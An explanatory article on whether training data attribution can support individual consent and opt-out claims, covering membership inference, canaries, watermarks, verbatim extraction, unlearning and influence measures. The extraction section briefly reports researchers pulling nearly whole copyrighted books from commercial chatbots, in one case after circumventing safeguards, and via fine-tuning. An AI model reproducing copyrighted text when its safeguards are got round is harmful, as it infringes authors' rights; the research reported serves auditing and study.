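# Can training data attribution support individual opt-out and consent claims?

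## Three questions in one consent claim

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples affected a machine-learning model's behaviour. Researchers developed its methods largely for their own purposes, such as tracing a model's mistakes to bad data. They now also interest writers, artists and private individuals whose material went into an AI system without their agreement. These people may want to know whether their data was in the training set, whether it affected a particular output, and whether its effect is gone from the model. These are separate questions, and a different kind of method addresses each.

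### How training turns text into parameters

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English most tokens are roughly whole words. In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four tokens. The next token is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The model first calculates a score for each token (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, respectively) from its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

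Suppose the training text continues with "all". The loss, a measure of how poor the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Here it is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training then moves each parameter a small step the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

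In the simplest model, the four scores are the parameters. The gradient for the correct token is its probability minus one, or −0.56, and the gradients for the wrong tokens are their probabilities, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With a step size of 0.5, the score for "all" rises from 1.2 to about 1.48 and the other three fall. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.54, and the loss drops to about 0.6.

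In a real network, the scores for every prediction come from the same billions of parameters. A training step on one sentence therefore also shifts predictions on other text, and later steps on other text shift them again. A model can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation, but its parameters contain no separate entry for a sentence that an engineer could find and delete. Image generators learn by the same procedure, except that their loss measures how well they reconstruct pictures instead of how well they predict words.

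Pretraining applies this process to a collection of text, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual amount at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as instructions paired with good responses. A person's text can enter at either stage. It can also reach an output without any training, because many current systems search the web while answering and copy from what they find.

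The system produces an answer by drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. In the four-token example, it would choose "the" about one time in three. Developers can make the draw more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95. At ordinary settings, the same prompt may produce a striking sentence on one attempt and something quite different on the next. Training data changes the probability of an output, but each output is still a single random draw.

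### Membership, influence and removal

Later sections return to the following invented case. A writer has published 40 posts on a personal website, each about 1,000 tokens long. A company collected all of them and included them in the 4 trillion tokens it used to pretrain a model. The writer's 40,000 or so tokens make up about one part in a hundred million of that corpus. The size is realistic, since *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The writer doesn't know about the collection until a friend passes on an answer from the company's chatbot that closely resembles one of the posts.

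One question is whether the posts were in the training set. Anyone with access to the corpus can check, once they have decided what counts as the same text. The writer doesn't have that access and would need membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training set. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) defines the task as finding which documents in a set of candidates were also used for training. Its method gives the model the opening of a document, samples many continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. The reasoning is that a model's output should resemble text from its training set more than other text.

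Data attribution addresses whether the posts shaped the chatbot's answer. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the field as the study of how each training example affects a model, for instance by measuring how deleting the example changes the model's performance. This is a counterfactual question about what the model would have done if the posts had been absent or had counted for less. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an exact answer depends on which behaviour one measures, how one changes the data, and how one trains the alternative model.

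One question is whether the effect of the posts is gone from the model. Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model, but the term is now used loosely. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs. If the company installs a filter that blocks the writer's sentences, users stop seeing them, but the model's parameters don't change.

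All of these methods refer, explicitly or implicitly, to a missing model, one trained without the data. But they address different questions about that model, so answering one leaves the others open.

A writer may have shown that their posts were in a chatbot's training data, but the chatbot might have given the same answer without them if hundreds of other pages covered the same ground. OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. A match is very good evidence that the text was in the data, but the developers warn users against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

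An output that repeats a post does not prove that the post was in the training set either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of its training documents and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted those 50-token passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some had survived in the corpus as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others were predictable, such as sequences that count upwards. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to around 1%. The passages were short and the models small by present standards, so these percentages may not hold for current systems.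 The experiment does show that whether a post was "in the training set" depends on how much overlap counts as membership.

Even after a person's data is removed from the training set, a retrained model can still produce the output that prompted the complaint. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures under Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can draw a recognisable Mickey because people had taken and licensed their own photographs of the character. Conversely, if the company retrained without the writer's posts and the chatbot's answer changed, the posts might not be the reason, since two training runs on identical data can produce models that respond differently to the same prompt. The earlier model would also still have been trained on the posts,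 even if the company left them out of the next one.

### What "my data" can mean

A data source is the unit someone wants to credit or remove, such as one document or everything by or about one person. For the invented writer, the natural starting point is the 40 posts, which have a known author and known web addresses.

Facts about the writer are harder to locate, because many appear in text that other people wrote. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chat in which Alice tells Bob something private. If an engineer deletes Alice's messages, Bob's reply still contains the information. Deleting the whole conversation would still leave it in another chat, where Bob mentions it to someone else without Alice present. Similarly, a local newspaper profile might mention the writer's illness, and a company that searched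 its corpus only for text by the writer would miss the profile.

Copies and quotations are a further complication. Suppose a discussion forum has reposted several of the writer's posts with a few words changed. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested the effect of such copies in *Mosaic Memory*. They generated artificial 100-token passages, made ten versions of each with a few tokens replaced, scattered the versions through public-domain books, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. When each altered copy had four tokens replaced, the model retained the original passage almost as strongly as it did after ten exact repetitions. They also found that almost 30% of duplicated passages in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, had at least one further copy that differed by four tokens or fewer. A developer who removes only exact duplicates will leave these copies in place.

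Images raise the same difficulty. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company that receives a person's deletion request should delete only photographs of that person alone, or also family pictures, or even photographs with the person in the background. The broader options include photographs in which other people have their own interests.

The choice of unit affects the answer to every later question. A membership test on a single post can draw on about 1,000 tokens, whereas a test on the whole site can pool evidence from 40 posts. The unit also affects influence. If the forum reposted a post in full, leaving out only the original may change the model very little, because the model still trains on the copy, while leaving out both could change it noticeably. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of its members' effects. Adding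 up separate scores for each post could therefore understate the writer's contribution.

What the company has to find for removal depends on the unit. The company can locate 40 pages by their addresses. Finding every page that mentions the writer requires a search, which will miss some pages and include others about people with the same name.

The unit matters even for protection that a developer builds in from the start. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one unit of data can change the distribution of models that training might produce. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google model with such a guarantee, where the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A fact that occurs in only one sequence leaves essentially no trace in the model's responses, but the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The writer's 40,000 tokens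 would occupy at least about 40 sequences, so the guarantee would hide a detail from a single paragraph much better than a theme that runs through all the posts. Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

### Consent, objection and payment

Consent in the strict sense requires the company to ask first and collect nothing until the writer agrees. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, recommend this opt-in arrangement over the more common opt-out one, in which collection goes ahead unless the person acts to prevent it. If a company took the posts without asking, the writer needs to establish only that they were in the training data, not that they changed the model. Bogen and colleagues add that blocking certain outputs may not remedy use without consent.

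The writer can also give or refuse consent only for their own posts, not for the newspaper profile or for the forum's other users. Brown and colleagues go further and argue that individuals cannot give informed consent to language-model training at all, partly because so much of their private information appears in other people's text, and partly because researchers are still working out the risks. Further research may weaken the second reason but not the first, because people will still write about one another.

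The writer objects after the model has already been trained on the posts. King and Meinhardt distinguish withdrawing consent from a right to object to the use of one's data, which a person may have even if they never consented. An opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that content should stay out of training, can keep the posts out of the next collection, but it doesn't change the existing model. A writer who wants the posts out of that model is asking for removal and needs a way to check that it happened.

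Payment assumes that the use continues. A flat licence fee requires only a record that the posts were in the corpus, but a royalty on each output requires an estimate of how much the posts influenced it and a defensible rule for converting that estimate into money. *GUDA* (2026) presents a method for attributing an image generator's output to groups of training images, such as those in one artistic style, and suggests that it could support fair compensation for artists. The method uses an unlearning step to estimate how the generator would have behaved without a group. The paper warns against relying on that step when removal must be verifiable, because it does not guarantee that the data is gone.

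## Testing whether a person's data was in the training set

The writer can't search the company's corpus, so any evidence that the corpus contains the posts has to come from the model. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so that text should get slightly higher probability than comparable text the model wasn't trained on. Membership inference tests for that difference.

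### Scoring a document

The tester runs a document through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual score is the average logarithm of those probabilities:

L(d) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here d is the document and T is the number of tokens in it. The score is the training loss with its sign reversed, so a score nearer to zero means the text is more predictable.

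On its own, the score mostly reflects how ordinary the text is. A standard cookie notice scores well on almost any model. Some tests correct for this without a second model. One divides the score by the document's size after compression, and another, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens. A reference model, meaning a comparable model trained without the document, allows a better correction. The tester scores the document with both models and subtracts:

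reference ratio = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

The reference ratio gets its name because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose the company's model gives one of the writer's posts a score of −2.90 and the reference model gives it −2.95, while a cookie notice gets −0.40 from both. The raw score makes the notice look more like training data, but the reference ratio is higher for the post (0.05) than for the notice (zero).

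Finally, the tester sets a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test catches, but also the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise the test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

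A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for accusing anyone. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a writer who tested 20 models that had never seen their posts would expect to accuse one developer wrongly. An accuser therefore needs a high threshold, and the test's usefulness depends on how many texts from the training set still score above it.

### Choosing the wrong comparison

A membership test's false-positive rate holds only for the kind of non-member it was measured on. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) tested non-members that closely resembled real members, mainly using image models. The false-positive rate on these was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. An accused developer could discredit the accusation by showing in court that the test wrongly identifies such images as members. Rezaei and Liu compare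 this with firearm matching, where examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% in studies that always included the right gun among the candidates, and 1.5% in a study that did not always include it.

Researchers testing language models have commonly made the mistake of separating members from non-members by date. They took older articles as members and newer ones as non-members, because a model can't have trained on text that appeared after its data collection ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a program can often sort the two groups by vocabulary alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that such "blind" methods, which never use the model, can far outperform published membership tests on the same benchmarks. Their own benchmark compares documents used before a given point in a model's training with documents used after it, because both come from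 the same distribution.

Results are much weaker once the comparison is fair. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) aligned members with non-members on three characteristics and filtered the non-members against the training corpus. The best of the 18 methods it compared reached an AUC of only 0.68.

### Why a membership test may prove nothing

Better benchmarks would not satisfy Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that no membership test on ordinary data can prove anything about a large commercial model. An accuser has to show that the model's score would be improbable if the developer had left the text out. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore a probability over training runs:

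false-positive rate = Pr(score crosses the threshold | the developer trained without the text)

A researcher with a small model can train it many times without the person's text and count how often the test still identifies that text as training data. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know its full training data or training procedure, and even if they did, they could not afford the training runs.

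Running the test on other texts that the model never saw doesn't measure the false-positive rate for a particular text. That rate is how often the test would flag the text across many models trained without it, and this check uses only one model. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain text happen to produce a model that predicts it perfectly, and no run does this for any other unseen text. The true false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but checking the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

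Other researchers have tried to build fairer comparisons. One group compared arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. This removes most of the drift in topics, but the test covers only material from around the cutoff. It also fails if the developer last downloaded arXiv a year before the cutoff, because the papers from the month before would not be in the training set either.

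Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once against held-out texts of the same kind. Its proponents suggested that an author could use unpublished drafts for the comparison. But final versions tend to be more polished than drafts and might score higher even on a model that wasn't trained on them. Publication also leads other web pages to discuss the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model trained on encyclopedia pages and reviews about the books, but not on the books themselves, would still assign a higher probability to the Harry version.

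The solution is to put the randomness into the data. If an author draws a text at random from N alternatives before publishing it, and a model's training did not depend on the draw, the chance that the real text ranks among the model's top k is at most k/N. This bound holds however the developer trained the model, and using it requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues identify random canaries, watermarks and verbatim extraction as three kinds of evidence that can provide such a bound, at least approximately.

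### Canaries and watermarks

A canary is a random string that an author plants in a document. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, chosen from a billion possibilities. If the real number ranks in the model's top 1% of those possibilities, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. Hiding the string in the page's code keeps readers from quoting it on other pages.

The guarantee limits false accusations, but the test can still miss data that was used in training. A developer's cleaning software may remove hidden text, and one short string among trillions of tokens may have no measurable effect. A developer could also paraphrase documents before training, and *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that evidence used in court must hold up even then. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data*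 (2026) proposes canaries that steer a document's topic, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. That AUC does not show how many documents the method would detect at a false-positive rate low enough to support an accusation.

Watermarking spreads the random signal through the prose. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and slightly favours the green ones as it words the text. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, and anyone with the key can count the green tokens in its output. Zhang and colleagues show a passage with 28 green tokens, where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

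The difficulty for one person is having too little text. Zhang and colleagues cite detection when as little as 5% of the training text carries a watermark. In the invented company's corpus, 5% would be 200 billion tokens, and the writer has 40,000. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a bound on false positives using only a model's answers, but demonstrates the method on fine-tuning, where one dataset can make up much of the training data. The method is therefore more useful to a publisher whose archive goes into fine-tuning than to a blogger whose posts went into pretraining. Neither canaries nor watermarks can help with posts that are already online without them.

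### Extraction as proof

Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long passage exactly, the match is very unlikely to be luck, because many other continuations were plausible. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, under the simplifying assumption that those outputs are about equally likely beforehand. In the standard test, the researcher supplies 50 tokens of a document and checks whether the model produces the next 50 (about 37 words).

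The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues seems to undermine this, since their retrained models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that near-copies had remained in the training data, so many of those passages were not truly absent from it. They propose running the same procedure on matched text that the model never saw. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones (the false-positive rate), so chance could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been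 in the training data. The two groups differ by date, a design that Zhang and colleagues criticise, but a shift in topics is a poor explanation for 50 matching tokens in a row.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared a book from the training data with a later book by the same author. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but effectively nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data. Failing to extract a text is therefore no evidence that the developer left it out.

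Many of the memorised passages are too unlikely to ever appear in a conversation. A tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can therefore find much more memorised text than one who sees only its answers.

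Commercial chatbots usually show only their answers and have safeguards against copying. Even so, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after circumventing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without circumvention, whereas GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and then refused to continue. For most of the copyrighted books they tried, they recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages don't measure how much today's chatbots would reproduce.

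*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 can extract up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. The measure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts include detailed summaries of the passages, which can supply names and phrases, and nobody ran the procedure on books published after the models' training. Cooper, who also worked on the two extraction studies above, accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about citing the paper in court.

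All of these results concern books, including some of the most copied texts in the world. Similar results are much less likely for an obscure blog post, so its writer would probably have to rely on weaker statistical traces.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured those traces by comparing a model trained on certain documents with one trained without them. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's data, recipe and several of its training runs. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a "mid-training" stage of 50 billion more, during which the step size falls steadily to zero. The researchers repeated this stage with the same random seed, and therefore the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the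 tokens with documents of their own. They used the institute's published run as the control.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The two documents in each pair matched in source, length and predictability, and a coin flip decided which one to use in training. The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose chosen document was used in training once. The researchers had already excluded any document that shared more than 40 consecutive words with anything in the model's earlier training data.

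A single exposure had a small but clear average effect. The included document gained on average 0.0221 more log-probability per token than its partner, or about 2% more probability for each token, and it gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But the difference varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.0309), so the scores of included and excluded documents overlapped heavily.

With the control run as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its token-level noise, which the researchers call standardising, raised that share to 8.8%.

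Separate thresholds for each kind of document helped more, raising the rates to 16.5% and 31.4%. They helped because training on thousands of arXiv papers also made other arXiv papers more probable. Papers that neither run had seen gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being included. A single threshold high enough to exclude these unseen papers also excludes many documents of other kinds that were in the training set. With a separate threshold for each kind, the plain ratio caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

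No real accuser would have the exact control run, so the researchers also tried weaker references. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives, with the standardised version in brackets. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to test a whole collection.

| Reference model | AUC | Caught, one threshold | Caught, threshold per kind | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control run | 0.767 | 3.8% (8.8%) | 16.5% (31.4%) | 13 |
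| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% (8.1%) | 8.2% (20.2%) | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% (2.0%) | 2.8% (2.6%) | 87 |
| None (average log-probability) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – |

Collections are easier to test because the noise averages out. The average effect was 0.71 times the standard deviation of the pair differences, so the average difference over n pairs should lie about 0.71 × √n standard errors above zero, which is 2.6 for 13 pairs. A test with a 5% false-positive rate requires about 1.6, and 13 pairs exceed that threshold roughly 80% of the time (80% power).

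However, averaging does not correct for a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that were in neither run's training set, and the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

Repetition made single documents much easier to detect. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At 1% false positives, the test detected 6% of papers seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. Each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so these rates are rough.

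Later training erased much of the effect. Documents used in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. They were still about as detectable at the end as later documents, because the larger steps early in the stage had given them a larger initial effect. This result depends on how the step size falls and may not hold for other training schedules.

The researchers then put both models through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into a chat model. About 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and for StackExchange posts it fell from 0.962 to 0.745. A test that works well on a raw model may do considerably worse on the chatbot made from it.

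The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of training, because the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the 4-trillion-token pretraining. They placed each document at the start of a training window, which probably made detection easier, and they tested only methods based on token probabilities. They chose the plain reference ratio in advance but added the standardised version, the separate thresholds and the collection test later. Most importantly for the objection by Zhang and colleagues, they knew which documents were in the training data. Their error rates are for this model and these documents, so an accuser can't assume they apply to a company's chatbot.

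### What a flag is worth

Even if an accuser had a test that caught 3.8% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the probability that a flagged document was a member would still depend on the share of tested documents that were members.

If half of 10,000 documents are members of the training set, the test flags 190 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so about 79% of the flagged documents are members. If only a tenth are members, the test flags 38 members and 90 non-members, and that share drops to about 30%. If 0.2% are members, the share is 0.8%.

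| Share of documents that are members | Flagged documents that are members, if the test catches 3.8% | If it catches 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 98% |
| 10% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 9% |

The last column uses the rate for StackExchange posts, the most favourable single-exposure result with the plain ratio. Even that rate gives weak evidence when members are rare.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while limiting the expected share of false identifications to 5%. With the plain ratio and one pool for all kinds of document, they could identify none of the 4,832 members, even when half of the candidates were members. With the standardised ratio, they identified about 54.

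The writer has to estimate the starting share from other evidence, such as server records of the company's crawler. If that evidence is strong, the membership test adds little.

### What the writer with 40 posts could show

The best evidence may be the answer the writer's friend passed on. The model very probably trained on the passage or a close copy if the answer repeats 50 or more consecutive tokens of distinctive prose, the friend had not pasted the post into the prompt, and the chatbot was not searching the web. An answer that only "closely resembles" the post may fall well short of this standard. The writer could also prompt the chatbot with the openings of all 40 posts, and should do the same with comparable texts that the model can't have seen. If the chatbot reproduces none of the posts, that would not show that the company left them out of the training data.

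The statistical approach treats the 40 posts as one collection. They are about 1,000 tokens each, close to the average of about 800 for the StackExchange posts in the OLMo 2 experiment, although personal essays are probably less formulaic. With a near-perfect reference model, the test would need 13 matched pairs at a 5% false-positive rate and about 31 at 0.1%, a more suitable level for an accusation, so 40 would be more than enough. With a reference as weak as the published checkpoint, the test would detect the collection only about half the time with 40 pairs, even at a 5% false-positive rate. The real figures could well be worse, because the company used the posts in pretraining, where trillions of later tokens may have overwritten their effect.

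To run the test, the writer would need the model's token probabilities and a reference model, both of which outsiders rarely have. Ahmed and colleagues could not get token probabilities from any of the four commercial systems. Training a reference model with the same recipe and data would take the company's cooperation and a very large budget. An earlier checkpoint is more realistic, if the company has published one from before it trained on the posts.

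The remaining requirement is about 40 unpublished texts by the same writer, from the same period, on similar subjects, and of similar length and polish. Drafts of the published posts are unsuitable, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues give. Finished posts that the writer decided not to publish are better, but the writer presumably had a reason for holding them back, which could affect the scores.

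The writer could avoid this last problem for future posts by preparing them in matched pairs and flipping a coin to choose which post in each pair to publish. If no model trains on the published posts or on anything derived from them, each has an even chance of outscoring its unpublished partner. Published posts would then score higher in 26 or more of 40 pairs only about 4% of the time. This limit on false positives holds for any scoring method and doesn't require retraining, although a poor reference model would make a real effect hard to detect.

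Even a positive result would not show how the posts reached the training set. If the discussion forum had reposted them, the model could have learned them there, and the test would give the same result even if the company had never visited the writer's site. A search of the company's corpus would settle the matter directly, but only the company can run it unless the law requires disclosure.

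## What it means to say that data shaped an output

Suppose the company searches its corpus and confirms that it trained on all 40 posts. The writer still has to show that the posts shaped the answer the friend received. That requires comparing the answer with a counterfactual, but several counterfactuals are possible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Three choices behind every claim of influence

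Li and colleagues define the influence of a training example on a query, the specific output whose origin someone is asking about, as an average difference:

influence = average of [B(counterfactual model) − B(actual model)]

B is a number that measures the model's behaviour on the query, and the average is over any randomness in training. The formula is undefined until someone chooses B, the change to the data, and the process that produces the counterfactual model.

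The writer could measure the probability of the chatbot's exact wording or of any answer that makes the same argument. Removing the posts might make the wording far less likely but leave the argument just as likely, because it also appears on other websites. The company could delete the 40 posts, delete the forum's copies as well, or keep everything but give the posts half weight. It could then train a new model from scratch, repeat the original run with the same random choices, or train the finished model a little further.

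Li and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for direct calculation. They ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence on each query, changed one choice at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Choice | Versions compared | Kendall's tau |
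|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, or raw score before conversion to a probability | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removing the example, or adding a tiny amount of weight to it | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removing the example, or adding 10,000 times as much weight | 0.771 |
| Process | One further training step, or five | 0.957 |
| Process | One further training step, or full re-optimisation after a tiny change in weight | 0.043 |

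These influences were calculated rather than estimated, so estimation error can't explain the low figures. In a small neural network for photographs, the rankings produced by removing an example and by adding weight to it were nearly unrelated (correlations of −0.05 and 0.06 at two different weights).

Two measures that always rise and fall together, such as the probability of a sentence and its logarithm, produce the same ranking for a given model, so the choice between them doesn't matter. A token's raw score can produce a different ranking because the token's probability also depends on the scores of its competitors. In the earlier four-token example, suppose a post raised the score of "all" from 1.2 to 1.4 and the score of "the" from 0.9 to 1.5. The probability of "all" would fall from 0.44 to 0.40, even though its score went up.

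The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 science questions. They had given 500 of these a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation that belonged to a different question. Several attribution methods found the training examples with wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 when the researchers measured the model's final answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured its explanation. Guessing would score about 0.1. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. A writer who objects to one paragraph of an answer should therefore measure that paragraph alone, since the rest of the answer may dilute the effect.

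The effect of data is also harder to define when a model generates some of its own training data, as many chatbots do in the later stages of training. If the posts had been absent, the model would have written different responses and then trained on those. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two definitions of a training event's effect. One replays the later data unchanged, and the other lets the altered model generate it afresh. Rege gives an example in which the same event helps under one definition and hurts under the other, and proves that replay alone does not, in general, contain enough information to work out the effect with fresh data.

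### Two copies of the same text

Even with all three choices fixed, overlapping sources make it hard to divide the credit. Suppose one of the writer's posts contains a distinctive sentence, and the forum has a copy of the post. The model could learn the sentence from either version alone.

| Versions in the training data | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| The writer's post only | 0.9 |
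| The forum's copy only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The leave-one-out effect is the change in probability after removing one source and retraining. It is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for both the writer's post and the copy, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. The leave-one-out effects therefore sum to 0, even though the two versions together account for most of the probability. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, states that its methods assume a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects, an assumption that fails badly with duplicates.

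The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the joint effect instead. Imagine adding the sources to an empty training set one at a time and recording how much each raises the probability when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

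A source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a measure of the model's behaviour, taken over every order in which the sources could be added to the training data. Suppose the sources are a writer's post and a copy of it. Whichever is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

Bai and Zhi (2026) work out the general case in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*. When there are two or more interchangeable copies, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value equal to the joint effect divided by the number of copies. With ten copies of the post, each would have a Shapley value of 0.08. They explain that a source's value depends on which other sources are present. The leave-one-out effect measures that value with all the other sources present, while the Shapley value averages it over smaller collections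 as well.

Calculating that average exactly requires training a separate model on every possible subset of the sources, which means four models for two copies but about 1.1 trillion for the writer's 40 posts.

### Blame, payment and withdrawal

The everyday test for blame, the but-for test, is whether the result would have happened without the act. It fails here because either version alone is enough to produce the sentence, so neither is necessary. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) points out that but-for reasoning misses such cases, and that Shapley values measure marginal contributions rather than identifying particular causes.

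Theories of actual causation handle duplicates by setting other causes aside. Without the forum's copy, removing the writer's post would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the post counts as a cause. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the usual score for responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of factors that one must set aside. Here k is 1, so the post's responsibility is one half. This suits blame better than a leave-one-out effect of zero, but with ten copies the score drops to one tenth, even though the company treated the writer in exactly the same way.

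To divide a payment among data owners, their shares must add up to the joint effect of their data. *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores* (2025) calls this property critical when people use the values as prices or payouts. Shapley values have it, but if payments were based on leave-one-out effects, neither owner in the example would be paid. Paying both owners for the full joint effect would distribute 1.6 for an effect of 0.8.

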